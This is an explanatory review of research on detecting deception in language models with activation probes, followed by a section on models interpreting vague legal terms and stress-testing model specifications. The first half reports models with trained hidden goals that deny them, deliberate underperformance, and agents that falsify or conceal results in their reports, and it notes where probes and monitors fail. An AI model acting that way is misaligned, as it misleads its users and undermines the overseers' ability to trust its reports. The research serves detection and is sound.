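A white lie meets both definitions, so any hesitation to call it deceptive is about how much its kindness and harmlessness should count. Omission is a matter of degree, because every report leaves something out and only some of the missing details matter to the reader. Like "intelligent", "deceptive" is judged on several scales, including what the speaker believes, whether they are in earnest, what they want the listener to think and how much the listener has at stake.

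### Why labels are hard to obtain

To test a detector, researchers need replies they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that there aren't yet enough such examples for strategic deception.

Detecting deception is hard partly because we have to work out what a model believes. Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. This works well for animals, because we can usually guess that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. With a chatbot, we are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. Its only actions are usually more words, so if it contradicts itself, we can't tell which statement reflects what it believes.

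Deceptive behaviour also comes at different levels. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Only a poker player who bluffs, acting on a belief about what the opponent will think, is clearly deceiving strategically. We could test the dog by checking whether it stops whining once the owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably acting on reflex, and researchers would have to vary what Alice seems to believe before they could conclude anything more.

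Many test sets get models to lie by putting them in a story, which gives another reason to doubt the label. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a Secret Service agent who is guarding a secure facility and knows about a security breach, and the President asks about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. Under MASK's rules, the reply would count as dishonest, although the model may only have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who had probably written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have drawn attention to how artificial the scenarios were.

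A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it rarely said otherwise under ordinary questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so they doubt that it was just following instructions. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief, it was sincere when it said "I am Qwen", and a test set that labelled the statement a lie would wrongly mark down a detector that classified it as honest.

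In a third example, Gemma 3 27B had to answer a multiple-choice question about viruses with a single letter, and the prompt stated that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal this, although Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable model might not have mentioned it.

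Some of these doubts come from missing information about the model, so more experiments could remove them. Others may be impossible to resolve. Smith and colleagues suspect that a current model's beliefs and goals are sometimes too indefinite to settle the matter. The first kind are relative borderline cases and the second are absolute ones, but a researcher assembling a test set often can't tell them apart.

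Researchers can partly get around the problem of labeling deception. If a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive, the label is clear. But a detector trained and tested on such cases may only detect the written intention, and this method labels any deception that the model doesn't write about as honest. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model so that they know what it believes, but to check that the training worked, they still need a way to tell what the model believes.

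### What must hold inside the model

Even with perfect labels, a detector can recognize new cases of deception only if something happens consistently when the model deceives. This would be easiest if a single feature were active in every lie.

At the other extreme, Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a huge table of stored answers. Some of the answers would be deceptive, but the table would store them in the same way as the rest. A more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. It may have no component that represents these attacks, because it finds each move through a separate search. Deception in a language model could likewise be a pattern in its behaviour with no common internal cause. Smith and colleagues expect this of simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception, which they think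 have separate mechanisms by default.

### How to train and score a deception probe

Most deception probes learn from pairs of instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* and use it on Gemma 2 9B. They insert a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" as the model's reply to two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They then average the layer 20 activations over all tokens of the reply except the last five. A logistic regression, the same kind of probe as in the "bird" example, learns to predict from these averages which prompt preceded the reply.

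Leaving out the last five tokens hides how the sentence ends, so the probe can't rely on whether the fact is true and has to use what the prompt changed in the model. "Deceptive" in this training data therefore means that the model was instructed to deceive, even if its reply is true.

A detector's recall is the share of deceptive items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest items it flags. Both depend on the threshold for flagging, since a lower one catches more deception but raises more false alarms. AUROC, called AUC in the experiments on harmful requests, doesn't depend on a threshold. For deception, it is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive item scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

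A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every deceptive reply at a strict threshold. Suppose a test has 10 deceptive and 100 honest replies. Two honest replies get the highest scores, followed by the 10 deceptive ones and then the other 98 honest ones. Every deceptive reply outscores 98 of the 100 honest ones, so the AUROC is 0.98. The detector catches all the deception if the operator allows a false positive rate of 2 per cent, but none if the limit is 1 per cent.

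### Fiction, white lies and narrower probes

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. Its average AUROC was 0.689, and it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive.

The probe also flagged some honest answers as deceptive. In one scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When a customer asked whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, and the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a mismatch between the reply and the role, so it flags a truthful answer when the role calls for a lie.

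They then wrote 16 pairs of prompts, each for a particular kind of deception, such as a white lie, a bluff or concealment, and trained a probe on each pair. For every test set, at least one of these narrower probes beat the standard one.

| Test set | Standard probe | Best narrower probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (the prompt asks for a lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
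| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately poor test performance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column is too optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best-scoring probe for each set by its results on that same set. A single probe that they chose in advance for all ten sets averaged only 0.721. The largest gain, on known facts, started from an AUROC of 0.374, which means that the standard probe ranked honest replies above deceptive ones more often than not. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, so more than three-quarters of the improvement could come from correcting the direction of the ranking.

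A fairer test used new data, and the researchers knew beforehand which kind of deception it contained. The probe matched to that kind beat the standard probe for 12 of the 16 kinds, but it was among the three best probes for only 8. Choosing a probe to suit the expected kind of deception helps, but not reliably.

The narrower probes are of little use for white lies. The white-lie probe's scores correlated at 0.84 or higher with those of the probes for forgery, trickery, evasion, exaggeration and false alarms. An operator who wants to catch forged documents but ignore polite compliments therefore can't rely on the two probes to tell them apart. Fiction looks more promising, because the researchers also trained probes on harmless behaviour such as joking and role-play, and the scores from these probes formed a separate group.

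### A larger training set and two kinds of denial

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the most successful probes so far. They look only for knowing falsehoods, deliberately excluding misleading omissions, which avoids some of the labelling problems. The training set has 163,016 conversations, nearly all of which contain the evidence needed to label them. In many, the model answers a question and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" If the first answer contradicted a fact given earlier, "Yes" is a lie and "No" is honest. As a result, the labels have an unusually low estimated error rate of 0.74 per cent.

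The probes are also more flexible than a single direction. The most flexible is a small neural network that takes activations from six layers and many tokens as input. To score a reply, the researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtract the probe's score after one answer to that question from its score after the other answer. Anything that affects both scores equally, such as a fictional setting, cancels out.

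In one test, AI agents worked on an ordinary task while following instructions to complete a hidden one. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one collection of such tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored only the agents' visible actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent on Qwen3.5-397B, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the hidden task onwards than a monitor using Kimi K3.

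Another test used politically sensitive questions that models from China are known to answer falsely. All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. However, the researchers kept only answers that another model had rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for how likely they were to contain a falsehood. This is reasonable for testing whether the probes detect lies at all, but it removes the half-true and evasive answers that people would probably disagree about.

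The researchers trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to have a hidden goal. If its instructions say that the user is an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. If they say that the user is on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. It tells both kinds of customer that it has no such goal. With the threshold set for a 2 per cent false positive rate, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2 per cent of those to free customers, which is no better than flagging 2 per cent of replies at random.

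Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the contrast to the model's persona. During training, they kept the model's behaviour towards free customers close to that of the original model, which had no hidden goal. The persona that answers these customers may therefore "believe" that it has no hidden goal, in which case its denial would be sincere but false. One could even call the denial true, since the model doesn't promote Bird Labs to these customers. The explanation fits the training, but a probe that missed a real lie would give the same scores.

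Whatever the explanation, an inspector who questions the model as a free customer would learn almost nothing from the probe about how it treats enterprise customers. The case is vague because the speaker could be either the whole trained network, which has a goal and denies it, or the persona that the prompt calls up, which may have nothing to hide.

Context also matters for a second model with a hidden goal, which deliberately underperforms in mathematics. The AUROC for its denials was only 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal until it saw the example.

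In these tests of hidden goals, the activations added little to what could be learned from the models' outputs. The researchers also compared the probability each model gave to admitting it had been untruthful with the probability it gave to denying it. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

### Omissions in an agent's report

Agents that carry out tasks have more chances to mislead by omission, because users usually see only the final report. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as email, shopping and music. They pressured the models, for example with a notice from a supposed authority or a failed tool. Another model then compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and sorted misleading reports into three kinds.

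Falsification is an explicit claim that the record contradicts. For example, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote its own text file under the same name, sent that and reported that it had sent the printable label. Concealment is leaving out an important fact that the agent already knew, in a report that seems complete or should mention it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs a user had asked for but gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future use. It then marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions. Equivocation is evasive wording that plays down a known problem.

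Here, a report counts as deceptive if it misleads the user about something important, whatever the agent intended. This avoids much of the difficulty that Smith and colleagues describe, but someone still has to decide which facts are important. The evaluating model could also answer "uncertain", and the researchers excluded those runs from each model's deception rate. The rates ranged from none of 472 runs for Claude Opus 5 to 25 per cent of 459 runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models produced misleading reports, and for seven of them, most of the misleading reports that the researchers could classify were falsifications.

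Zhang and colleagues also tested probes on real runs by Gemini models. They had no access to Gemini's activations, so they fed the transcripts to a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. These probes measure how GLM represents a deceptive transcript, so they can't detect anything Gemini represented internally that isn't in the transcript.

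| False positive rate | Falsifications caught (37 runs) | All three kinds caught (39 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

Lowering the false positive rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the number of falsifications caught from 21 to 7. With so few runs these percentages are rough, but they show the same problem as the made-up example with an AUROC of 0.98. The second column hardly tests omission, because concealment and equivocation together contributed only two runs. Adding the probes for these two kinds of deception reduced the number of runs caught at a 2 per cent false positive rate from 21 of 37 to 14 of 39, probably because three probes have three chances to raise a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold.

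### When most alarms are false

How useful a detector is also depends on how common deception is. If a share q of items is deceptive, the detector has recall r and its false positive rate is f, then the share of its alarms that are true is

r·q / (r·q + f·(1 − q))

If 1 item in 1,000 is deceptive, a million items include 1,000 deceptive ones. At its 2 per cent threshold, the falsification probe flags 568 of these, along with 19,980 (2 per cent) of the 999,000 honest items. Only 568 of its 20,548 alarms, or 2.8 per cent, are therefore correct.

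Tightening the threshold to a false positive rate of 1 per cent lowers the share of true alarms to 1.9 per cent, because the probe then catches only 189 deceptive items and raises 9,990 false alarms. Even if the probe caught every deceptive item at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, only 4.8 per cent of its alarms would be true. With a recall of 56.8 per cent, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.06 per cent for half the alarms to be true. If 1 item in 10 were deceptive, however, 76 per cent of the alarms would be true even at the 2 per cent threshold.

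The calculation treats both rates as rates per item, but Zhang and colleagues measured recall per run and false positives per turn. A run averaged 16 turns, so an honest run has several chances to set off an alarm. If the AUROC compares whole runs, it limits the share of honest runs that the probe can have flagged. Every flagged honest run scores higher than every missed deceptive run, so each such pair is in the wrong order. The probe missed 43.2 per cent of the deceptive runs, and only 2.1 per cent of all pairs of an honest and a deceptive run were in the wrong order. It therefore flagged at most 2.1/43.2 of the honest runs, or about 5 per cent. At that rate, only about 1 alarm in 90 would be true.

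Borderline cases alone can produce as many false positives as an operator can tolerate. Suppose that 5 per cent of a service's traffic is fiction and a probe wrongly flags half of it. The false positive rate is then at least 2.5 per cent, even if the probe flags nothing else. An operator with many novelists among its users can't rely on a rate measured on ordinary questions and answers.

### One direction, several, or a correlate?

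If deception had a single direction in activation space, a probe trained on one kind of lie would work on others. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, which were instructed to deceive in three ways. The table shows the probes' AUROC for the largest model.

| Trained on | Tested on false answers to factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
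|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe perfectly detects the kind of deception it was trained on, but its performance on the other kinds is mostly close to chance or below it. An AUROC of 0.15 means that the probe scores an honest reply as more deceptive than a deceptive one 85 per cent of the time. Retraining the probes at the layers that suited the other kinds of deception hardly helped.

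Kumar's second argument against a single direction is weaker. A probe that used only the dimension along which the activations varied most had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, and it needed about five dimensions to exceed 0.90 in every model. But the dimension with the most variation needn't have anything to do with deception. The ordinary probe also scores each reply along a single direction, w, and its AUROC on false answers was at least 0.998. So one direction is enough within each kind of deception, but no single direction works across all three.

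The near-perfect scores may also come from detecting something other than deception. In 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" replies to factual questions, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probe separated these replies from honest ones as well as it did real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. Natarajan and colleagues would say that such a probe detects the intention to deceive, but Kumar's result is equally consistent with the probe detecting only that the prompt asked for deception.

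Changing the model's writing style can also make a probe fail. When Kumar told the 27-billion-parameter model to write like a pirate, a poet or a robot, among other styles, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485, no better than chance. A new probe trained on four of the styles scored 0.983 on four others. Kumar attributes the original failure to narrow training data, but most of the recovery came with a change of layer. The new probe read a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four test styles, so the varied training added about 0.06. Kumar also showed that the probe's scores were not just a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word, because removing the effect of that uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

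Kumar tested only instructed lies, but an overseer mainly worries about lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous cases, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to. Luikham computed a difference-of-means direction for each setting from the model's replies. The cosine between the two directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions, so they share a component but differ in much else.

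Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round. A probe trained on spontaneous cases had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on deceptive replies and its accuracy on honest ones) of 98 per cent on instructed cases. In the other direction, the best result was 89 per cent. The gap between the two directions was much larger when the probe also had to classify the kind of deception. After training on instructed cases, it recognized only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions, although it labelled 99.5 per cent of honest replies correctly. Because it scored 100 per cent on instructed lies, a test on those alone would not reveal that it misses most spontaneous deception, which is the kind that matters.

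The directions also affect what the model does. Adding the direction for instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score on the prompts for spontaneous deception from 6 to 85 out of 100. The direction worked best when Luikham took it from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception.

Detectors may be responding partly to the persona a model adopts. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models play deceptive and honest characters and used the difference between the average activations for the two as a direction. They tested it on lies in which a model claims not to know the answer to a dangerous question, when other tests had shown that it does. In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every "I don't know" has an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

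To remove wording as a clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that used exactly the same sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. The three main persona directions then did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen, and their advantage on Gemma was borderline at most. One of the three still beat random directions on Mistral. So the persona directions had mostly been picking up the wording of a denial.

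A direction for knowledge did somewhat better. To find it, the researchers asked a model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, and inserted the same denial after each one. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly on two of the four models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. It may partly reflect the questions' subject matter, since a text classifier could distinguish the two sets 95 per cent of the time.

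These experiments suggest that deception is represented by several partly overlapping directions rather than a single one. They also show that a probe can reach a nearly perfect score by recognizing an instruction, a style or a phrase. A general detector may still be possible. The probes in *Telling FIBS* are not limited to one direction and were trained on 28 families of examples, which may be why they work on so many kinds of lie. But they detect false statements, so they don't solve the problem of omission.

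Luikham's study has the best evidence on omission. A probe trained on spontaneous cases recognized 92.5 per cent of new fabrications but only 77 per cent of new omissions. The labels may explain some of the difference. The language model that assigned them agreed with a human rater about omission 82 per cent of the time, and it sometimes labelled a reply an omission for leaving out details the user hadn't needed. The concept is vague about which details a user needs, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be replies on which careful people would also disagree.

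## Open-ended words in statutes and in rules for AI models

Legislators and AI developers write rules for cases they can't foresee, and many of these rules contain words with fuzzy boundaries. The best-known example is a rule against vehicles in a public park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined in 1958. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *Speaking of Language*, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) ask the same question about skateboards, wheelchairs and ambulances.

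The skateboard and the ambulance are doubtful for different reasons. Whether the rule applies to a skateboard depends on where the boundary of "vehicle" lies. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but the people who made the rule probably wouldn't want to keep it out when someone has collapsed on the grass. A model that classified every object as people do could still apply the rule badly if it ignored the rule's purpose.

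### Polling people about vehicles

Many American judges start from a text's ordinary meaning, which is how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who said during a hearing that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. For a judge who agrees with Roberts, a model's answer is right if it passes the human-match test.

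The law professor Kevin Tobia published such a poll in 2020. He asked more than 2,800 English speakers whether various objects are vehicles, and found that neither dictionaries nor large collections of everyday text reliably predicted their answers. Dictionary definitions tend to be broad enough to include doubtful objects, while everyday texts mostly mention typical vehicles such as cars. But judges have neither the time nor the money to run a poll for each disputed word, as Corbo (2026) points out in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*.

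McAdams and Engel, in *Asking GPT for Ordinary Meaning*, put the vehicle questions to a GPT model instead. Some prompts failed, and the best one asked the model to rate its belief on a scale. They then told the model which rule the word appeared in, or what purpose the rule served, the information that decides the ambulance case. They see great potential in the method but also good reasons for caution, one being that they knew the human answers when they picked the best prompt. A judge with a new word has no human answers to compare with, and can't assume the prompt that worked for "vehicle" will work again.

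### Why a judge might ask a model

Kevin Newsom, a judge on a US federal appeals court, brought the idea into judicial opinions. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard, and the daughter later got hurt on it. The contractor's insurance covered landscaping, so Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of that word. The answer was that landscaping means altering the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. In *United States v. Deleon*, he asked about the phrase "physically restrained", because it was unclear whether threatening someone with a gun counts as restraining them.

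According to Corbo's summary, Newsom argued that models learn from ordinary language, cost little or nothing to use and can use context to identify which sense of "bat" a speaker means. He also recommended that judges publish their questions and the models' answers. This would make the method more open than the usual practice, in which judges pick one dictionary definition over others and rarely explain why. Miller (2025) adds in *Extraordinary Meaning* that nobody will develop a potentially more powerful tool if lawyers rule it out without discussion.

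A study by Martínez, described by Purushothama and colleagues, also gives the idea some experimental support. Martínez took disputed terms from decided US cases and compared GPT-4's answers with those of judges, lawyers and laypeople. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 per cent of the items, and on 83 per cent of those with a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can track the public's consensus at least as well as courts do. Courts are the right comparison, because a model that is wrong one time in six would still be better than a judge who is wrong more often.

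Newsom listed drawbacks as well. Models can output false information, and they reflect little of how people speak offline. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", it described only the sled, although in some regions the word also means a stocking cap. Lawyers might also search for a prompt that gives the answer they want. *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty*, a guide from the consumer group United Policyholders, reports that Newsom got slightly different answers when he entered the same prompt twice in *Deleon*. A change in a definition's wording matters only if it changes who wins, but a judge may not be able to tell in advance whether it will.

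Stein et al. (2026) object in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models have a reliability gap, because they may not give the same answer each time, and an epistemic gap, because even a consistent answer may not reflect what ordinary people understand. Corbo adds that if many courts rely on the same model, they all repeat its mistakes, a problem computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture. An appeal court that uses the model to check a lower court's reading would repeat them too.

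### One question in nine forms

Purushothama and colleagues tested for both gaps with 138 short scenarios about insurance claims. In one, a car policy covers "car accessories", and the owner claims for a damaged GPS device that was in the car. More than 1,300 Americans had judged the scenarios for an earlier study, with about 30 people answering "yes", "no" or "can't decide" for each one. The researchers gave the scenarios to GPT-4, the much older GPT-2, and 13 Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took each model's verdict from the probabilities it gave to possible first words of its answer, such as "yes" and "no".

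They asked each question in nine forms that should all lead to the same verdict. The table shows how often the verdict on each form differed from the model's majority verdict across all nine. It combines the results for all 15 models, and the percentages are calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Form of the question | Verdict against the model's majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered: yes or no? | 9% |
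| Is John covered: no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered: yes or no? | 24% |
| Choose: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

The 15 models and 138 scenarios made 2,070 model-scenario pairs. Only 9 pairs had the same verdict in all nine forms, and deciding every answer by coin toss would have produced about 8.

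Many of the models leaned towards one answer rather than answering at random. A model that says "yes" to everything accepts the claim when the question is "Is John covered?" and rejects it when the question is "Is John not covered?", so it counts as inconsistent on every scenario. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the models gave the same verdict for at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of those gave it for all 138. These models' verdicts barely depend on the facts, so they fail the human-match test however stable they are.

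GPT-4 was much more consistent. On average, 1.6 of its nine verdicts on each scenario differed from the majority verdict, compared with 2.9 for all the models together and 3.3 for coin tosses. But its nine verdicts all agreed on only five scenarios.

Some forms of the question would confuse people too. The researchers concede this for "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", and since their human data come from a single form, we don't know how consistent people would have been. Leaving out the four forms with the highest percentages raises the share of unanimous verdicts to 33 per cent, compared with the 6 per cent that coin tosses would give. Most of the remaining questions are simple enough that a careful person should rarely contradict themselves. A lawyer could exploit this inconsistency by trying different forms until the model gives the desired verdict, then showing the court only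 that answer.

### Matching the crowd

To compare the models with people, the researchers scored each model's answer by subtracting the probability of "not covered" from that of "covered". They then fitted a straight line to predict the share of people who said "covered" from this score. On the plain question, GPT-4's scores accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in the human shares. The largest instruction-tuned Llama reached 52 per cent, and no other model exceeded 27 per cent with any form of the question. When the human answers were used to choose the best cut-off for each model, GPT-4's scores matched the majority verdict on 83 per cent of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched it on 61 per cent.

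Noise in the human data explains little of the shortfall, because with 30 answers per scenario the typical error is at most 9 percentage points.

GPT-4 was also too decisive. According to the fitted line, a little over 80 per cent of people agreed when it put all its probability on "covered", and about 30 per cent still thought the policy covered the loss when it put it all on "not covered". A judge who saw only GPT-4's confident "no" would not learn of this disagreement, an example of the ambiguity collapse that critics also see in content moderation.

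In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage, but only 17 per cent of people did. The prompt may have contributed to this difference, because it told GPT-4 to consider only how people understand "internal source", and a bathtub seems to be one. People may have objected that paint isn't water. If so, GPT-4 answered sensibly about the phrase but poorly about the claim. A judge who asks about a single word could make the same mistake.

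These models are all old, and larger ones are more stable. Purushothama and colleagues mention a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who collected new human judgements and tested GPT-5. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording but still didn't match human judgements well. Schneider and Anastasopoulos report that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller models but still give some implausible answers. They suggest that judges use models to generate arguments for and against a reading, then check those arguments themselves.

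This progress makes models easier to predict, but it also removes a warning sign, because a judge who gets opposite answers to two versions of a question knows not to trust either. If a newer model gives the same implausible answer to every version, rewording the question won't expose the mistake, and the judge can find it only by comparing the model's answer with people's answers.

### A number and a phrase

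People who write new rules, unlike judges applying existing ones, can choose between a number and an open-ended phrase. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) mainly tested whether an emotional story can sway a model that is supposed to follow written rules, but the rules it gave to eight models included both kinds.

The models, which included GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3 8B, decided nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency care. Each case came with either an emotional story or a neutral passage of about the same length. In one case, a loan applicant had a credit score of 672 and the rule required 680, so a story about hardship should not have helped. The stories changed the approval rate by only −0.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4).

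Those nine cases had clear answers. Chun and Elkins then added three that were close to the line.

| Case | Approved or prioritized | Change with the emotional story | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan: credit score of exactly 680, debt payments at 39.8% of income (limit 40%) | 100% | 0 points | 0 to 0 |
| Emergency care: blood oxygen of 92%, heart rate of 118, intermittent confusion | 74.3% | −0.6 points | −11.1 to +10.6 |
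| Missed deadline: 40% of the work done, rule asks for "substantial progress" | 76.7% | +8.2 points | −1.5 to +17.9 |

The loan applicant barely met every requirement and was approved in every run. The case is close to the line but not doubtful, because whoever wrote the rule set the minimum score at 680, and a score of 680 meets it.

The story had its largest effect on "substantial progress", a phrase that leaves the decision to the reader. With the story, Llama 3 8B approved the appeal 50 percentage points more often, and Grok 4.1 Fast 37 points more often. But the evidence is weak. The interval for all eight models together includes zero, and the other six must have moved about 3 or 4 points in the opposite direction on average. Each model had only about 20 runs with the story and 20 without, so a single model's figure could be off by as much as 30 points either way. These two results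 were also the most striking of 24 combinations of model and case. Chun and Elkins treat the result as a hypothesis for a larger study.

Another test gives stronger evidence that verdicts are harder to predict when the criteria are verbal. The researchers changed a decisive fact, for example by raising the credit score from 672 to 700, and counted how often the models gave the new correct verdict. The models did so 97 to 100 per cent of the time in four financial and medical cases, but only 44 and 55 per cent of the time in two grade appeals that depended on the student's documentation. Some of these failures may be defensible readings rather than mistakes, since reasonable people can disagree about whether a document is good enough, but either way they make the verdict harder to predict.

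All three models tested on unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723, made the right decision every time, so familiarity with common thresholds doesn't explain the success with numbers. But stories can still affect a model's decisions when the rule contains a number. In five immigration cases with deadlines or income limits, the stories had no effect on six models, while Llama 3 8B approved 6.1 points more often with them (interval 3.2 to 8.7).

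A rule with a precise number is predictable but looks arbitrary near the line, because an applicant with a score of 679 is practically identical to one with 680 but gets the opposite answer. For a criterion like "harmful", nobody has a number to use.

### Stress-testing the rules for models

AI developers face this problem when they write specifications, long documents of principles and examples that describe how a model should behave. They use these documents in training, often by having another model judge whether replies comply with them. Vague wording can therefore affect both the training signal and later checks of the model's behaviour against the text.

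In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points by writing requests in which two good principles conflict. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, one of three models wrote a user request in which a reply has to trade one value against the other, plus two versions that each favour a different value. In one example, a user wants an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. After removing refusals and unfinished requests, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios.

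Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied to them. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and then matched each reply to a point on the scale. It did this for both values. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations:

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

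The researchers counted a D of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. If six models score 5 and six score 2, D is exactly 1.5. When only one of twelve models differs from the rest, D reaches that level only if that model scores at one end of the scale and all the others score at the opposite end. In a set of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models. This is weak evidence of how often models disagree in everyday use, because the researchers designed every scenario to create a conflict.

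Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement is a sign of faults in the specification, using five OpenAI models and OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one public at the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the whole specification and judged whether each of the models' replies complied. A reply was flagged if at least two of the three judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

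| Scenarios (1,000 in each row) | No reply flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because if five very different replies all fail, the document may not allow any acceptable reply. All five failed in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed least and in 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most.

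Zhang and colleagues say that disagreement between models strongly predicts problems in the specification. All five models' replies fail more than thirteen times as often when disagreement is high, so disagreement is a good way to choose scenarios for a person to read. But even in the group with the most disagreement, at least one reply passed in about 90 per cent of scenarios. Five failures don't prove that the specification is at fault, because the models come from one company and could share a flaw in their training. The researchers support their interpretation with examples they read closely, such as requests where helping breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions. They don't report how many of the flagged scenarios revealed an actual fault in the specification.

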